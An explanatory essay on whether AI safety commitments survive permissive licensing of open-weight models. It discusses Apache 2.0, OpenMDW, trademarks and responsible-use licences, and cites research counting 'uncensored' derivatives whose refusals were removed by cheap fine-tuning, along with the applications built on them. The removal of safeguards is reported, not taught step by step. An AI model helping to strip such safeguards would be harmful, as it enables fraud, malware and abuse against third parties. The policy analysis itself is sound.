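# Can safety norms survive permissive licensing through reputation and naming alone?

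## What does a permissive licence give away, and what does it keep back?

Under a permissive licence, the owner of software or an AI model lets anyone use, change and share it, on light conditions such as keeping the copyright notice. The MIT License and the Apache License 2.0 are among the best known. Programmers have used them for decades, and AI developers now apply them to models too. Some of those developers also make safety commitments, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or promising to test every version before release. The licence leaves anyone who downloads the model free to undo that work. The developer still has its name, perhaps a certification mark (a mark that others may use on products meeting a set standard), and the freedom to praise or disown what other people make. It is an open question how far these can sustain safety norms, meaning shared expectations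 about the safeguards developers should provide and the uses they should rule out.

A trained model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The law firm Cooley warns companies in *Unlocking the Weights* that open-weight does not mean open source, because many open-weight models come with custom terms on commercial use, redistribution or branding. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, and can also change how it behaves by training it further on examples they choose, which engineers call fine-tuning. The changed copy is a derivative, and a derivative that someone keeps developing separately from the original is a fork.

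Safeguards are measures that limit harmful behaviour. Developers train some into the weights, so that the model declines certain requests, and build others around the model, such as a filter that screens questions and answers. A company that runs its model as an online service can filter every user's exchanges with it. When the weights are downloaded, whoever runs the model decides whether to run the filter too. Cooley lists safeguards against inappropriate content among the duties that pass to the organisation deploying the model.

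In a hypothetical case, a laboratory publishes a model, M, under Apache 2.0. It has trained M to refuse to help with weapons and fraud, and it supplies a filter. On M's web page, it promises that every later version will have the same safeguards, with published test results. A stranger downloads M, fine-tunes it until it no longer refuses, leaves out the filter, and uploads the result as M2 to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Has the stranger broken the licence?

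### The grants and the conditions

The MIT licence sets the fewest conditions. Its wording lets people deal in the software "without restriction". The telecoms company Orange uses it for a web design toolkit, and Orange's *License FAQs* list one requirement, which is to keep the licence and copyright notice. They also list many permissions, including commercial use and modification.

Apache 2.0 is longer and more exact. Section 2 of the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License, Version 2.0* (2004) gives everyone a perpetual, worldwide, free and irrevocable copyright licence to copy the work, make derivatives and distribute both. Section 3 adds a patent licence, which a user loses by suing over patents in the work. Section 4 sets the conditions for passing copies on:

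- Recipients must get a copy of the licence.
- Changed files must carry prominent notices that the distributor changed them.
- The source form of a derivative must keep the original's copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices, where they still apply.
- If the original came with a text file named NOTICE, the derivative must reproduce the attributions in it.

The stranger can meet all of these conditions in a few minutes. In the notice of change, the stranger has to record that the files changed but need not mention that the change removed the refusals. The laboratory would achieve little by writing its safety commitment into the NOTICE file in the hope that it would travel with every copy, because under section 4 the contents of that file are informational only and cannot modify the licence. Section 4 also lets the stranger put different terms on M2 as a whole, so long as the stranger's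 use of M complies with the Apache licence.

The licence also does not bind the laboratory to its own safety commitment, which is a public statement on a web page and not part of the licence. Under Section 7, the laboratory supplies the work "as is", without warranties of any kind unless the law requires them or the parties agree to them in writing.

OpenMDW (Open Model, Data and Weights) is a newer permissive licence that lawyers and engineers wrote specifically for models. A model release can include weights, training data, software and documentation, and the Linux Foundation's *Why We Built the OpenMDW License* (2025) gives as one reason for the project that it may be unclear whether a software licence covers trained weights. The foundation, a non-profit that hosts open source projects, released version 1.1 in May 2026. That August, its executive Michael Dolan submitted the text to the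 Open Source Initiative, which reviews and approves open source licences (*For Approval*, 2026). The licence grants permission to deal in the materials without restriction, under copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights. People who redistribute them must keep the licence text and the applicable notices of origin, but Dolan points out that they don't have to state changes, as Apache requires. If the laboratory had chosen OpenMDW, M2 could lawfully have appeared without any notice that somebody had altered M.

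*OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (2026), a census signed "cross" on the licence's own website, found 48 groups of model releases under OpenMDW at the end of August 2026. They came from 12 publishers, and 30 of the groups came from the chip maker NVIDIA.

OpenMDW-1.1 contains one condition about conduct. Users lose all their rights under it if they sue anyone claiming that the model materials infringe a patent or copyright, unless the other side sued first. In *For Approval*, Red Hat's lawyer Richard Fontana (2026) objected that similar clauses in familiar open source licences cover only patent suits, and that a programmer who believed a model had copied their code could lose the right to use related software by going to court. Dolan answered that people should not exploit a licence while arguing that the licensed material is unlawful. Reviewers argued at length over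 this clause even though it is close to existing practice, so a clause ending the rights of anyone who strips out safeguards would be much harder to get approved.

It is also unclear whether the licence's conditions bind anyone. Copyright protects original works, and Dolan told TechTarget, for *A legal minefield*, that a file of weights is "basically data", with no copyrightable work in it. Another participant in the licence review, John Colagioia (2026), took much the same view in *For Approval*, while claiming no experience of copyright litigation. Courts may disagree, but if they don't, a publisher will struggle to enforce even a notice requirement against someone who copies only the weights. The same doubt applies to any stricter term that rests on copyright, but not to rights in a name.

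### The name stays behind

A trademark is a name or logo that shows buyers who is behind a product, and its owner can stop others from using it in confusing ways. Section 6 of Apache 2.0 expressly withholds permission to use the licensor's trade names, trademarks or product names, except for "reasonable and customary use in describing the origin of the Work" and for reproducing the NOTICE file.

In *Trademark Undefined Behavior* (2022), the lawyer Kyle E. Mitchell observed that no common open licence gives up trademark rights, and that the name is a large part of what companies such as Red Hat withhold. Anyone may use the code, but rivals may not sell their own products under Red Hat's name. Mitchell raised the idea of a licence in which every contributor gives up the name too, but conceded that firms quietly relying on their trademarks could not use it.

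OpenMDW-1.1 is less explicit. TechTarget reports that it excludes trademark rights, but its text contains no such exclusion. The grant names four kinds of right, and trademarks are not among them. The list begins with "including", so a user could argue that it is open-ended. That argument looks weak, because the licence gives permission to deal in the model materials, and a developer's public reputation is not one of them. An explicit exclusion would have settled the question. *The Model License*, another permissive licence for weights, includes one, granting "no trademark or publicity rights".

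Developers who use OpenMDW act as though they have kept the rights to their names. For example, the AI company Poolside releases coding models under version 1.1 and also publishes trademark guidelines, last updated in June 2026. Outsiders may describe a product as "built with" Poolside, in plain text, where that is accurate. They may not use the company's marks in their own product names or imply that it endorses them, and open source integrations that use the name must state that they are not affiliated with Poolside. The guidelines also bar people from displaying the marks on any website whose content or activities would violate the company's acceptable use policy. Poolside therefore makes a rule about harmful uses, which the permissive licence does not contain, a condition of displaying its name.

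The stranger must keep the laboratory's notices with M2 and may truthfully describe it as a derivative of M, but has no permission to present it as the laboratory's product. The laboratory's name therefore stays attached to a model that lacks the laboratory's safeguards, and a hurried reader may mistake the credit for an endorsement.

### Why an open source licence cannot carry a safety condition

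If the laboratory had added a term to its licence forbidding fraud, or requiring every derivative to keep the refusals, the licence would no longer have been open source. Rule 6 of the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) prohibits any restriction on using a program "in a specific field of endeavor". Its examples are business and genetic research, and its stated purpose is to keep licensors from shutting out commercial users. The rule makes no exception for harmful fields, so a ban on surveillance would violate it just as a ban on commerce would. A duty to keep safeguards would also violate rule 3, which requires a licence to allow modifications and their redistribution. Under the annotations to rule 5, a licence may include a reminder to obey export laws but may not make those restrictions its own terms.

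Open source licences can carry only a few kinds of condition, and a requirement for safeguards is not one of them. The lawyer Pamela Chestek (2026) offered a test for licence conditions in *For Approval*, during the OpenMDW review. She defines software freedom as the ability to do anything one wants with the software, and says the few tolerated conditions indirectly help the common stock of software to grow. These are giving credit, passing on the licence text, disclaiming warranties, and copyleft, which obliges people to share their changes on the same terms. Safeguards may help the commons too, by keeping the public's trust in it, but requiring them would still take permissions away from the next user, which the current open source definition forbids however good the reason.

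In return, Rule 4 lets a licence require derivatives to "carry a different name or version number". The rationale is that users have a right to know who is responsible for their software, and authors have a right to protect their reputations. The definition therefore treats naming as the remedy for an author who dislikes what others have done with the code.

Developers don't have to license their models permissively. TechTarget reports that the analyst Stephen O'Grady surveyed 68 models in May 2026 and that 40 of them were not closed. Half of the 40 counted as open weights and the other half only as "weights available", a category that can include use restrictions. Responsible AI licences, for example, grant broad rights but set use restrictions that each user must pass on to the next.

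### What the laboratory can do about M2

Having chosen Apache 2.0, the laboratory has these courses open to it:

- Under copyright, it can insist on the notices, if the weights attract copyright at all. The stranger complies by adding some text, and M2 stays up. The laboratory cannot revoke the licence for M, though it can choose other terms for its next model.
- Under contract, it can ask business partners to promise separately that they will keep the safeguards. The promise binds those who sign it. The stranger, who signed nothing, has only the Apache licence to observe.
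- Under trademark law, it can object to the name. "M2" looks like the laboratory's own next version, which gives it a plausible complaint. A successful complaint ends with the same weights under another name.
- If it owns a certification mark, it can withhold the mark from M2. This matters only to people who look for the mark before they download.
- It can disavow M2 in public, explain what the stranger removed, and recommend other derivatives. It can also ask Hugging Face to take M2 down, but that decision belongs to Hugging Face.

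Trademark, certification and disavowal all influence what people believe about M2, and therefore whether they choose it, but none of them restores the refusals.

### What it would mean for the norm to survive

The norm might survive in the original release, in the sense that M keeps its safeguards and the laboratory keeps its promise for later versions. The stranger cannot prevent this, because only the laboratory can break its own commitment. The norm's survival here depends on whether the laboratory would lose enough by breaking that commitment to deter it from doing so.

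A more demanding standard requires most derivatives to keep the safeguards. Whether they do depends on many people the laboratory has never met, and is hard even to measure. The OpenMDW census warns that repository counts are misleading because hubs contain many mirrors, format conversions and compressed copies of the same model.

Or the norm might survive in the sense that most people use models with safeguards, even if most derivatives lack them. Suppose people publish a hundred derivatives of M and ninety lack safeguards, but nearly everyone keeps using M itself. The norm has then failed among derivatives but held among users. The reverse is true if ninety keep the safeguards but most people choose M2, which lacks them. Names and reputations have their best chance of preserving the norm among users, since they influence which model people pick.

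Even that would not stop a determined wrongdoer, who needs only one working copy of M2 and may prefer it because the laboratory has disowned it. If a single user can cause the harm, a norm can fail to prevent it even when almost everyone else follows the norm.

Asking whether names and reputation can do this alone means setting aside three other kinds of control. The first is a use restriction enforced through the licence. The second is law that imposes safety duties whatever the licence permits. Trademark law is an exception and stays within the question, because a name would protect very little without it. The third is control of access. The laboratory could have kept M's weights on its own servers and offered the model only as a service, and the stranger could not then have fine-tuned it without the laboratory's help.

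## What happens to a model's safety training once anyone can copy it?

Removing the refusals from a downloaded model costs little. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) describes a team that stripped most of the protections from a large model in 2024 for under $200. Noam Schwartz, who heads the AI security company Alice, told NPR that the work used to take a senior employee of a leading laboratory and now takes an internet connection and a $400 laptop (WYSU, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, 2026). The altered model stays about as useful as before. In Sokhansanj's tests, roughly 3% of the answers from altered models were errors or nonsense, compared with none from unaltered models.

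Researchers have tried to build safeguards that resist this. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found, in an *International AI Safety Report* update on technical safeguards, that a little further training can reverse protections meant to withstand tampering, and they called the methods available for open-weight models "immature". Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) rate it as the hardest safeguard to strip out after release, in a statement of research priorities from a meeting in Singapore, but the model may lose useful knowledge too. This safeguard doesn't depend on a licence or a name, because M2 also lacks whatever M never learned, unless the stranger teaches it.

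Safeguards can also weaken when nobody means to remove them. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes M to summarise patients' notes. The training examples include no dangerous requests, so the training doesn't reward M for refusing them, and the weights behind the refusals may shift along with the rest. Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported this effect in a 2023 paper, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* The hospital might then share its model, and other organisations might adopt it without repeating the safety training. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) treats this as a supply-chain risk. The researchers tested well-documented models chosen from about 2,700 derivatives of four small models, including some whose makers had removed the refusals on purpose. A sample chosen that way cannot show how common accidental loss is.

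The developer also cannot repair copies that are already out. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the full *International AI Safety Report 2026* that nobody can recall weights after release and that a developer cannot make users adopt a later fix. If the laboratory strengthens M's safeguards next year, the copies people have already downloaded will not change.

### Counting the altered copies

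People who deliberately remove a model's safeguards usually call the result "uncensored". The most recent count of such models is *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by 10a Labs. The company searched Hugging Face for 55 terms suggesting removed safeguards, some of them in Chinese or Japanese, and checked everything published by 15 prolific accounts. It found 17,727 candidates from January 2024 to early March 2026. A language model then sorted them and discarded about 30% as irrelevant. The rest included 3,471 original models whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards and 8,164 repackaged copies, mostly compressed to run on ordinary computers.

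For most of the period, people published about 89 new originals a month. The rate rose to about 338 a month after software that automates the work appeared in November 2025.

Making uncensored models and spreading them are largely separate activities. At least 1,055 accounts published originals, and 61% of those published only one. Just 24% of all producers also repackaged models. Repackaging is far more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of the copies. One of the three converts models of every kind, and only 6% of its more than 26,000 conversions were uncensored.

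On average, each original led to 2.4 copies, but the distribution is very uneven, and one producer's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies. Copies also spread beyond the hub. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face and found that a third had spread to other platforms. So if the laboratory persuaded the stranger to withdraw M2, compressed copies might well remain under other people's accounts, some perhaps without the original's licence terms.

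10a Labs also searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, for software that uses these models and found 1,643 applications that build in an uncensored model, recommend one or use one by default. It classed 411 of these (25%) as explicitly malicious, which covers tools for hacking, fraud and writing malware. The rest could serve good or bad purposes. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37% of the total.

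That 25% is a share of applications whose developers had already chosen an uncensored model, so it doesn't measure how much open-model use is malicious. It also gives every application equal weight, regardless of how many people use it. Most of these projects seem to be small. GitHub users give stars to projects they like, and all 1,643 together had about 11,600 stars, or around seven each.

Sokhansanj tested whether the altered models do what their makers advertise. He searched Hugging Face for similar terms up to September 2025, found 8,608 repositories (the pages and files under which people publish models), and ran 20 of the altered models along with five unaltered ones. Each received 50 unsafe requests on matters such as fraud, election disinformation and physical harm. The altered models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the unaltered ones with 19.2%.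 10a Labs quote a lower figure for the altered models, 74.1%, from the preprint of the same study. Both figures describe the small group of altered models that Sokhansanj tested, not all 8,608 repositories.

Lin and colleagues found a similar gap with different questions and a larger group of models. The 84 uncensored models they tested answered 69% of harmful requests without refusing, compared with 23% for 22 models with safeguards. Altering a model therefore does reduce refusals, but altered models still refuse some harmful requests and unaltered ones comply with a fair number. One of Sokhansanj's unaltered models complied with 39%.

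None of these studies measures the share of all derivatives that lack safeguards. Sokhansanj's 8,608 repositories were well under 1% of the more than two million models on Hugging Face at the time, but that total includes image and speech models and vast numbers of plain copies. To estimate the share, someone would have to run a random sample of derivatives, since running them all would be impractical. Lin and colleagues counted 700,000 language models on Hugging Face in mid-2024 and allowed at least ten minutes to install each, so installing them all on one machine would take more than thirteen years.

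Keyword searches also produce both false positives and false negatives. Sokhansanj's terms included "roleplay", which can match a fiction-writing model whose safeguards are intact. 10a Labs relied on a single pass by one language model, with no human check, and did not measure the model's error rate.

The bigger worry is models whose descriptions don't disclose the change. Lin and colleagues tested keyword search on 2,436 models whose status they had already established from the models' descriptions, and it classified only 74% correctly. Most of their uncensored examples carried an "uncensored" tag, so keyword search probably does worse on models without one. Their own method traced what each model was derived from. For instance, one model's description didn't say whether it had safeguards, but listed a training dataset known for harmful content. This method finds more of the undisclosed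 cases, though Lin and colleagues had gathered most of their candidates by keyword.

### Names that advertise the removal

The researchers could find thousands of these models because their makers had labelled them. Uploaders put "uncensored" or "unfiltered" in the name, the tags or the description. Their audience wants a model that doesn't refuse, but can't try every derivative on the hub to find one, so an uploader who hid the change would lose most of that audience.

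This is partly good news for the laboratory. If the stranger calls the derivative "M-uncensored" instead of M2, a company looking for a customer service model can tell the unsafe copy from the safe one by its name and avoid it, without anyone having to threaten a lawsuit or set up a certification scheme.

The same word helps people who want the unsafe copy find it, since anyone can type in the search terms that the researchers used. The label also affects which models get copied. One of the three big repackaging accounts chose models because their names or metadata contained such words, which would warn off an ordinary company. It published 936 compressed copies, 11% of all those that 10a Labs counted.

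Some people have respectable reasons for looking for a model with its safety training removed. NPR's report mentions cybersecurity research and police forces that might simulate a terrorist attack. Others object on principle to a few companies deciding what a model may talk about, as one developer of removal software told NPR. Public disapproval from the laboratory is unlikely to embarrass people who hold that view.

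Readers can also learn much more from a label's presence than from its absence. A model called "M-medical" may have all of M's safeguards. It may also have lost some by accident, probably without the knowledge of the person who named it, or someone may have removed them without saying so. 10a Labs could not trace 6.3% of the repositories it identified to an original model, mostly because someone had repackaged a model under an invented name with no record of its parent. Without the original laboratory's name, readers have no way to connect such a model with anything that laboratory has said about it.

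Uploaders also label models honestly only as long as doing so benefits them. If the laboratory went after everyone who used "M" and "uncensored" in the same name, or hubs began deleting models labelled "uncensored", uploaders could switch to neutral or coded names. Casual seekers would then have more trouble finding the models, which is of some value. Determined ones could still ask around, since Lin and colleagues found experienced users on underground forums helping newcomers choose models. Ordinary users, however, would lose the warning. A laboratory that wants its safeguards to stay in use may therefore do better to tolerate an accurate name it dislikes and object instead to derivatives like M2, whose name suggests that nothing important has changed.

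### What most people download

One could accept all of this and still think the norm is fairly healthy, because most people who use open models have no wish to remove the safety training. Bengio and colleagues concede in the 2026 safety report that "many users will not have the skill or incentive" to do it, though they worry about the highly motivated minority.

Download figures give this reply some support. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 mainstream open language models, and its September 2025 figures date from about the same time as Sokhansanj's.

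| Models on Hugging Face | Downloads by September 2025 | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| All 8,608 repositories from the search for altered models | 43.1 million | Sokhansanj |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a single ordinary model from Alibaba | 38.4 million | Sokhansanj |
| Alibaba's Qwen family | 325.4 million | Lambert and Brand |
| Meta's Llama family | 323.7 million | Lambert and Brand |

One ordinary model had nearly as many downloads as all the apparently altered ones put together, and the two big families had about fifteen times as many. The comparison is rough because Sokhansanj had no figures for about a tenth of the repositories and the two studies cleaned their data differently. More importantly, downloads are a poor measure of how many people use a model or how often. Lambert and Brand explain that automated testing systems fetch the same model repeatedly, while a company may download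 a model once and serve a huge number of customers from its own copy. A hobbyist may also download an uncensored model once and use it every day. The direction of these distortions is unclear, but they would have to be very large to reverse the comparison.

The 11,598 models that Lin and colleagues identified were downloaded nearly 180 million times in total, an average of over 15,000 each. This much higher figure includes models that never had safety training as well as models that lost it. The most popular, with about 20 million downloads, is an original release whose developer never gave it safeguards. The norm that M's laboratory follows was never universal among developers.

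The September 2025 figures also predate the surge in new uncensored models that began that November. NPR reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one common method, up from about 600 in 2024. But Lambert and Brand found that total downloads of mainstream models had also grown, reaching 2.04 billion by March 2026, six times the figure a year earlier. The uncensored share of downloads could therefore have risen or fallen since Sokhansanj's count.

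Evidence about actual use is thinner, because people mostly run altered models on their own machines, where the developer can't see their requests. On OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, Sokhansanj found one uncensored model out of 529 in October 2025. Data on privately run models are rare, but *Silent Brothers*, a joint project by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, reports 175,000 publicly reachable machines running open models in 130 countries, outside the monitoring that commercial platforms provide by default. About 23,000 of these machines produced most of the activity. The scan shows how much use escapes oversight, but any given machine may well be running a model with its safeguards intact.

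*State of AI* (2026), a study of over 100 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) passing through OpenRouter, found that creative role-play was far more popular than the usual focus on office work suggests. People who write fiction with a model are among the most likely to be irritated by its refusals, and 92 of the applications in the 10a Labs study were for sexual role-play or storytelling. Many users may want a less restrictive model without wanting anything dangerous from it, but some will take a model with no safeguards if that is the only less restrictive one available.

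Most people who can copy a model seem not to remove its safety training, and convenience may explain this better than commitment to safety norms. 10a Labs found that the number of new applications using uncensored models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began before the surge in new models and coincided with the growth of a registry that makes models easy to install. One family of uncensored models powered 30% of the applications, mainly because that registry offered it by default.

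If developers tend to install whatever is easiest, M's safeguards will stay in wide use as long as M is the easiest version to get. The laboratory's name helps, since people who have heard of M will look for the official page first. But a popular service that offered M2 as its standard download could draw away many of those users, including some who never wanted a model without refusals.

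## Did licences that forbid harmful uses hold up?

The laboratory could have chosen a stricter licence for M, but it could then no longer have called M open source. Many developers did something like this from 2022 onwards, using responsible AI licences, or RAILs. These licences have done badly as legal instruments so far. By the end of 2024, no developer appeared to have taken anyone to court over a forbidden use. A 2025 audit found the terms in almost none of the applications built on such models. Three large developers that once used restrictive terms have since released models under permissive ones.

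### How a RAIL works

The licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion, CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), begins with a grant almost as broad as Apache 2.0's. It gives anyone an irrevocable copyright licence to copy, change and distribute the model free of charge, as well as a patent licence.

An attachment lists eleven kinds of forbidden use. They include exploiting minors, harassing people, spreading false information to harm someone, and predicting whether a person will commit a crime. The first item bans any use that breaks the law. Some of the others, such as the ban on providing medical advice, cover things that are often legal.

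The licence also requires anyone who distributes the model or a derivative to include the restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in whatever agreement they use, and to give recipients a copy of the licence. They may choose their own terms for everything else. A new model trained to imitate the original counts as a derivative, and offering the model through a website counts as distribution. If everyone complies, the same restrictions apply to every later recipient.

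The licence sets out few consequences for breaking its rules. It has no general clause ending a violator's rights, and only the patent licence terminates, when a user sues over patents. CompVis reserves the right to restrict forbidden uses "remotely or otherwise", and users must make reasonable efforts to run the latest version, but a developer cannot disable a file on someone else's computer. A lawyer would probably argue that the copyright permission is subject to the licence's terms, so a person who breaks them is copying without permission. That argument requires a valid copyright in the weights.

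If the laboratory had used this licence for M, the stranger could still have published M2. The licence expressly permits fine-tuning and doesn't require anyone to keep the refusals. The stranger would only have had to attach the list of forbidden uses and the usual notices. M2 would then come with a ban on unlawful uses such as fraud but would no longer refuse to help with them, and nobody would breach the licence until they used M2 that way.

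At least one later RAIL is a little stricter. Its text, as reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of software licences, requires anyone who shares a modified model to document the changes to at least the standard of the original documentation. The stranger would presumably have to disclose removing the refusals, which Apache 2.0 does not require.

### A quick rise

The idea of licences that forbid harmful uses dates from 2018. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, interviewed four developers who had released models or software under such licences. All four had felt torn between wanting to share their work and worrying about what people would do with it. Traditional open source licences didn't address that worry, and one developer admitted that their team had neither the expertise nor the resources to adapt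 a licence.

Two releases in 2022 made the licences popular. BigScience, a research collaboration, published its multilingual language model BLOOM under a RAIL, and Stable Diffusion came out under the licence described above. McDuff and colleagues counted 209 RAIL repositories on Hugging Face in September 2022, or 1% of those with a licence. By January 2024 there were 41,700, or 24%, and only Apache 2.0 was more common. Another 3,566 used Meta's Llama 2 licence, which has its own list of forbidden uses.

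Much of the growth came from derivatives of a few well-known models. The makers of these derivatives had to pass on the list of forbidden uses whether they cared about it or not, so the 41,700 figure is not a count of separate decisions in favour of restrictions. RAIL models also ranked only fourth by downloads, so the most popular models tended to use other licences.

The share of models with use restrictions has since fallen. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, found such restrictions on 12.1% of almost 650,000 licensed models, compared with 61.5% under open source licences. The share had halved even though the 2025 count used a broader definition of a RAIL, but the number of restricted models had nearly doubled, to about 78,000. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, sorted the licences differently and put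 special machine-learning licences at 19.0% in April 2025. Developers were still choosing these terms in large numbers, but permissive releases were growing faster.

### Could a developer enforce one?

Copyright would be the best basis for a claim, because it binds even people who never agreed to anything. But Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that weights probably don't qualify for it in the United States. The US Copyright Office protects only what a human has created, and it has refused to register images that a machine produced from a written prompt. They think similar reasoning applies to weights, because developers choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers. American copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are in effect a procedure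 for turning an input into an output.

Courts protect compiled software, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though nobody writes it by hand, just as nobody writes a model's weights by hand. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler translates a program that a person wrote, whereas weights aren't a translation of anything a person wrote. They accept that copyright may well protect the code for running a model. Users can usually avoid that code by running the same weights with different software.

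The law may be different in Europe. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) suggests that weights could qualify as a database, under a separate right that protects the investment in making one. The United States has no equivalent right. A laboratory might therefore have a claim against someone who copied M in Paris but not against someone who copied it in Chicago.

Without copyright, the developer has to rely on contract, which binds only the people who agreed to it. Meta and Stability AI, the company that distributes Stable Diffusion, make people accept their terms before downloading from the official pages, and American courts generally enforce such agreements. But Henderson and Lemley point out that people regularly upload models again with the licence altered or missing, and they found a site that offered Stable Diffusion without showing any terms. Anyone who gets a model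 this way hasn't agreed to the terms. The duty to pass the list on should prevent this, but it fails if one person neglects it. The developer might have a claim against that person, if it can find them, but probably not against the people who get the model afterwards.

Even a valid contract can be unenforceable in an American court, because federal copyright law overrides some state-law claims that are in effect copyright claims. Courts disagree about how far this goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), one appeals court held that copyright law does not override an ordinary contract. In 2022, another held that it did override a claim against Google by Genius, a song lyrics site whose terms forbade copying. Henderson and Lemley think bans on harmful uses have a better chance than most AI terms, because they concern what people do with a model, not whether they copy it. They think limits on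 copying and modification are more likely to be overridden. So a court might uphold a ban on using M to impersonate people but refuse to enforce a rule against altering M's refusals.

Breaches are also hard to detect. A company that runs its model as a service can watch for misuse and close accounts, as OpenAI did in January 2024 with the developer of a chatbot imitating a presidential candidate. The laboratory cannot monitor someone who runs M on a private machine. If it found a fraudulent email, it would have to show that M wrote it, and the email may look just like an honest one. McDuff and colleagues support these licences, but they concede in their 2025 paper that tools for tracking whether people obey them are "severely lacking". Software can scan code to identify which model an application uses, but it is much worse at identifying what the application is for. McDuff and colleagues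 hope that watermarks in a model's output, or hidden fingerprints in the model itself, will eventually help.

Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over its responsible-use terms by December 2024, and in May 2025 McDuff and colleagues still described such clauses as untested. Meta had tried to control its LLaMA weights through copyright. In March 2023 it began sending takedown requests over the hosting of unofficial copies, regardless of how they were used, but it gave up as the copies spread and recipients started to contest the requests.

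Developers had many violations they could have sued over. People have used altered image generators to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent, which the licences for such models almost always forbid. The developers did not sue, but in August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued operators of websites that used open models for this purpose, basing the case on California's business code.

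Cost can't fully explain why developers haven't sued, since some of them are among the richest companies in the world. Henderson and Lemley put more weight on doubts about whether the terms are legally enforceable. A developer that sued and lost might also weaken every other developer's terms. As long as nobody sues, a cautious company's lawyers may keep treating the terms as binding.

### What happens to the terms downstream

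Jewitt and colleagues studied what happens to a model's licence when a programmer builds the model into an application. They took 9,112 models with more than 20 likes on Hugging Face, searched GitHub for Python files that named them, and checked that the code ran the model and didn't just mention it in a comment. They found 136,375 repositories that used 6,999 models. They then scanned the licence and notice files in each repository and compared the licence types they found with the model's.

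| Licence type | Kept by applications using a model with this licence | Share of all licences found in the applications |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning licences, including RAILs | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Share-alike | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Non-commercial | 6.7% | 0.9% |
| Copyleft | 25.3% | 6.3% |
| Permissive | 91.9% | 90.6% |

Only 0.4% of applications complied with the terms of a machine-learning licence, compared with 25.3% for copyleft. Jewitt and colleagues call this systemic non-compliance. They calculate that 35.5% of links between a model and an application broke the model's licence. In most of those cases, the programmer had put a permissive licence on an application that used a machine-learning model with licence restrictions.

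The right-hand column of the table suggests a milder reading. Programmers put permissive licences on about nine applications in ten, whatever the model's licence requires. They almost never choose a RAIL for their own code, whereas copyleft has been a normal choice for software for decades, so the gap between 0.4% and 25.3% is partly due to familiarity. Copyleft licences were about four times as common among applications built on copyleft models as among applications overall. Some programmers may well respect an upstream licence when they know what it requires, but people who like copyleft may also prefer copyleft models.

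A missing licence is not always a breach. Many applications don't contain the model, but download it from Hugging Face when somebody runs them. The Stable Diffusion licence requires people who distribute the model to include a copy of the licence, and a programmer whose application only downloads the model may not be distributing it. The programmer must still require users to respect the list of forbidden uses, but could do that on a website, which the audit didn't cover. The estimate also depends heavily on which rules the researchers apply. When Jewitt and colleagues used the European Commission's compatibility table, which does not cover the special terms of AI licences, the share of links in breach fell from 35.5% to 3.2%.

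Licences seem to survive much better when people build one model from another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. The derivative's licence differed from its parent's in 14.98% of 320,065 pairs. This average makes restrictive licences look more durable than they are, because it includes derivatives of permissively licensed models, whose makers had little reason to change the licence.

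When the licence did change, it usually became looser. Laufer and colleagues arranged the twenty most common licences in the order that best fitted the changes, and 84% of the changes went from an earlier licence to a later one. The terms for Google's Gemma models came first, followed by several Llama licences and RAILs. Gemma's terms required people to give recipients a copy of the terms and banned uses such as sexual chatbots, but the makers of derivatives most often replaced them with Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such rules. The order doesn't run perfectly from strict to loose, since one version of the RAIL comes after Apache 2.0.

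Laufer and colleagues infer that the pull towards openness is stronger than the fear of a lawsuit, but some of the drift may come from carelessness. They also found that a derivative's documentation is on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of derivatives carry text saying the documentation was automatically generated. A person who accepts a publishing tool's default text may drop the parent's terms without meaning to. Jewitt and colleagues calculated that a different choice of licence would have resolved 86.4% of the conflicts they found in applications, which also fits carelessness better than defiance.

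Neither study examined what people did with the models, so missing licence terms do not prove harmful use. The audit may count a weather application as a violation because it uses a RAIL model and declares an MIT licence, but it would not count a fraudster who copied every licence file correctly. Losing the terms still weakens the licence, because people who never see the list of forbidden uses cannot learn from it what to avoid, and are unlikely to have agreed to it.

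### NVIDIA, Google and DeepSeek loosen their terms

Under NVIDIA's open model licence of April 2025, a user's rights ended automatically if they bypassed, disabled or weakened any "safety guardrail" in the model. Another NVIDIA licence from the same month contained a similar prohibition.

This is close to what the laboratory would have wanted for M. The stranger would lose the licence by removing the refusals, whatever anyone later did with M2. A breach would also be far easier to detect than fraud on a private computer, since the laboratory could download M2 and ask it dangerous questions. It's unclear whether refusals trained into the weights count as a guardrail "contained in the Model", because the licence didn't define the term.

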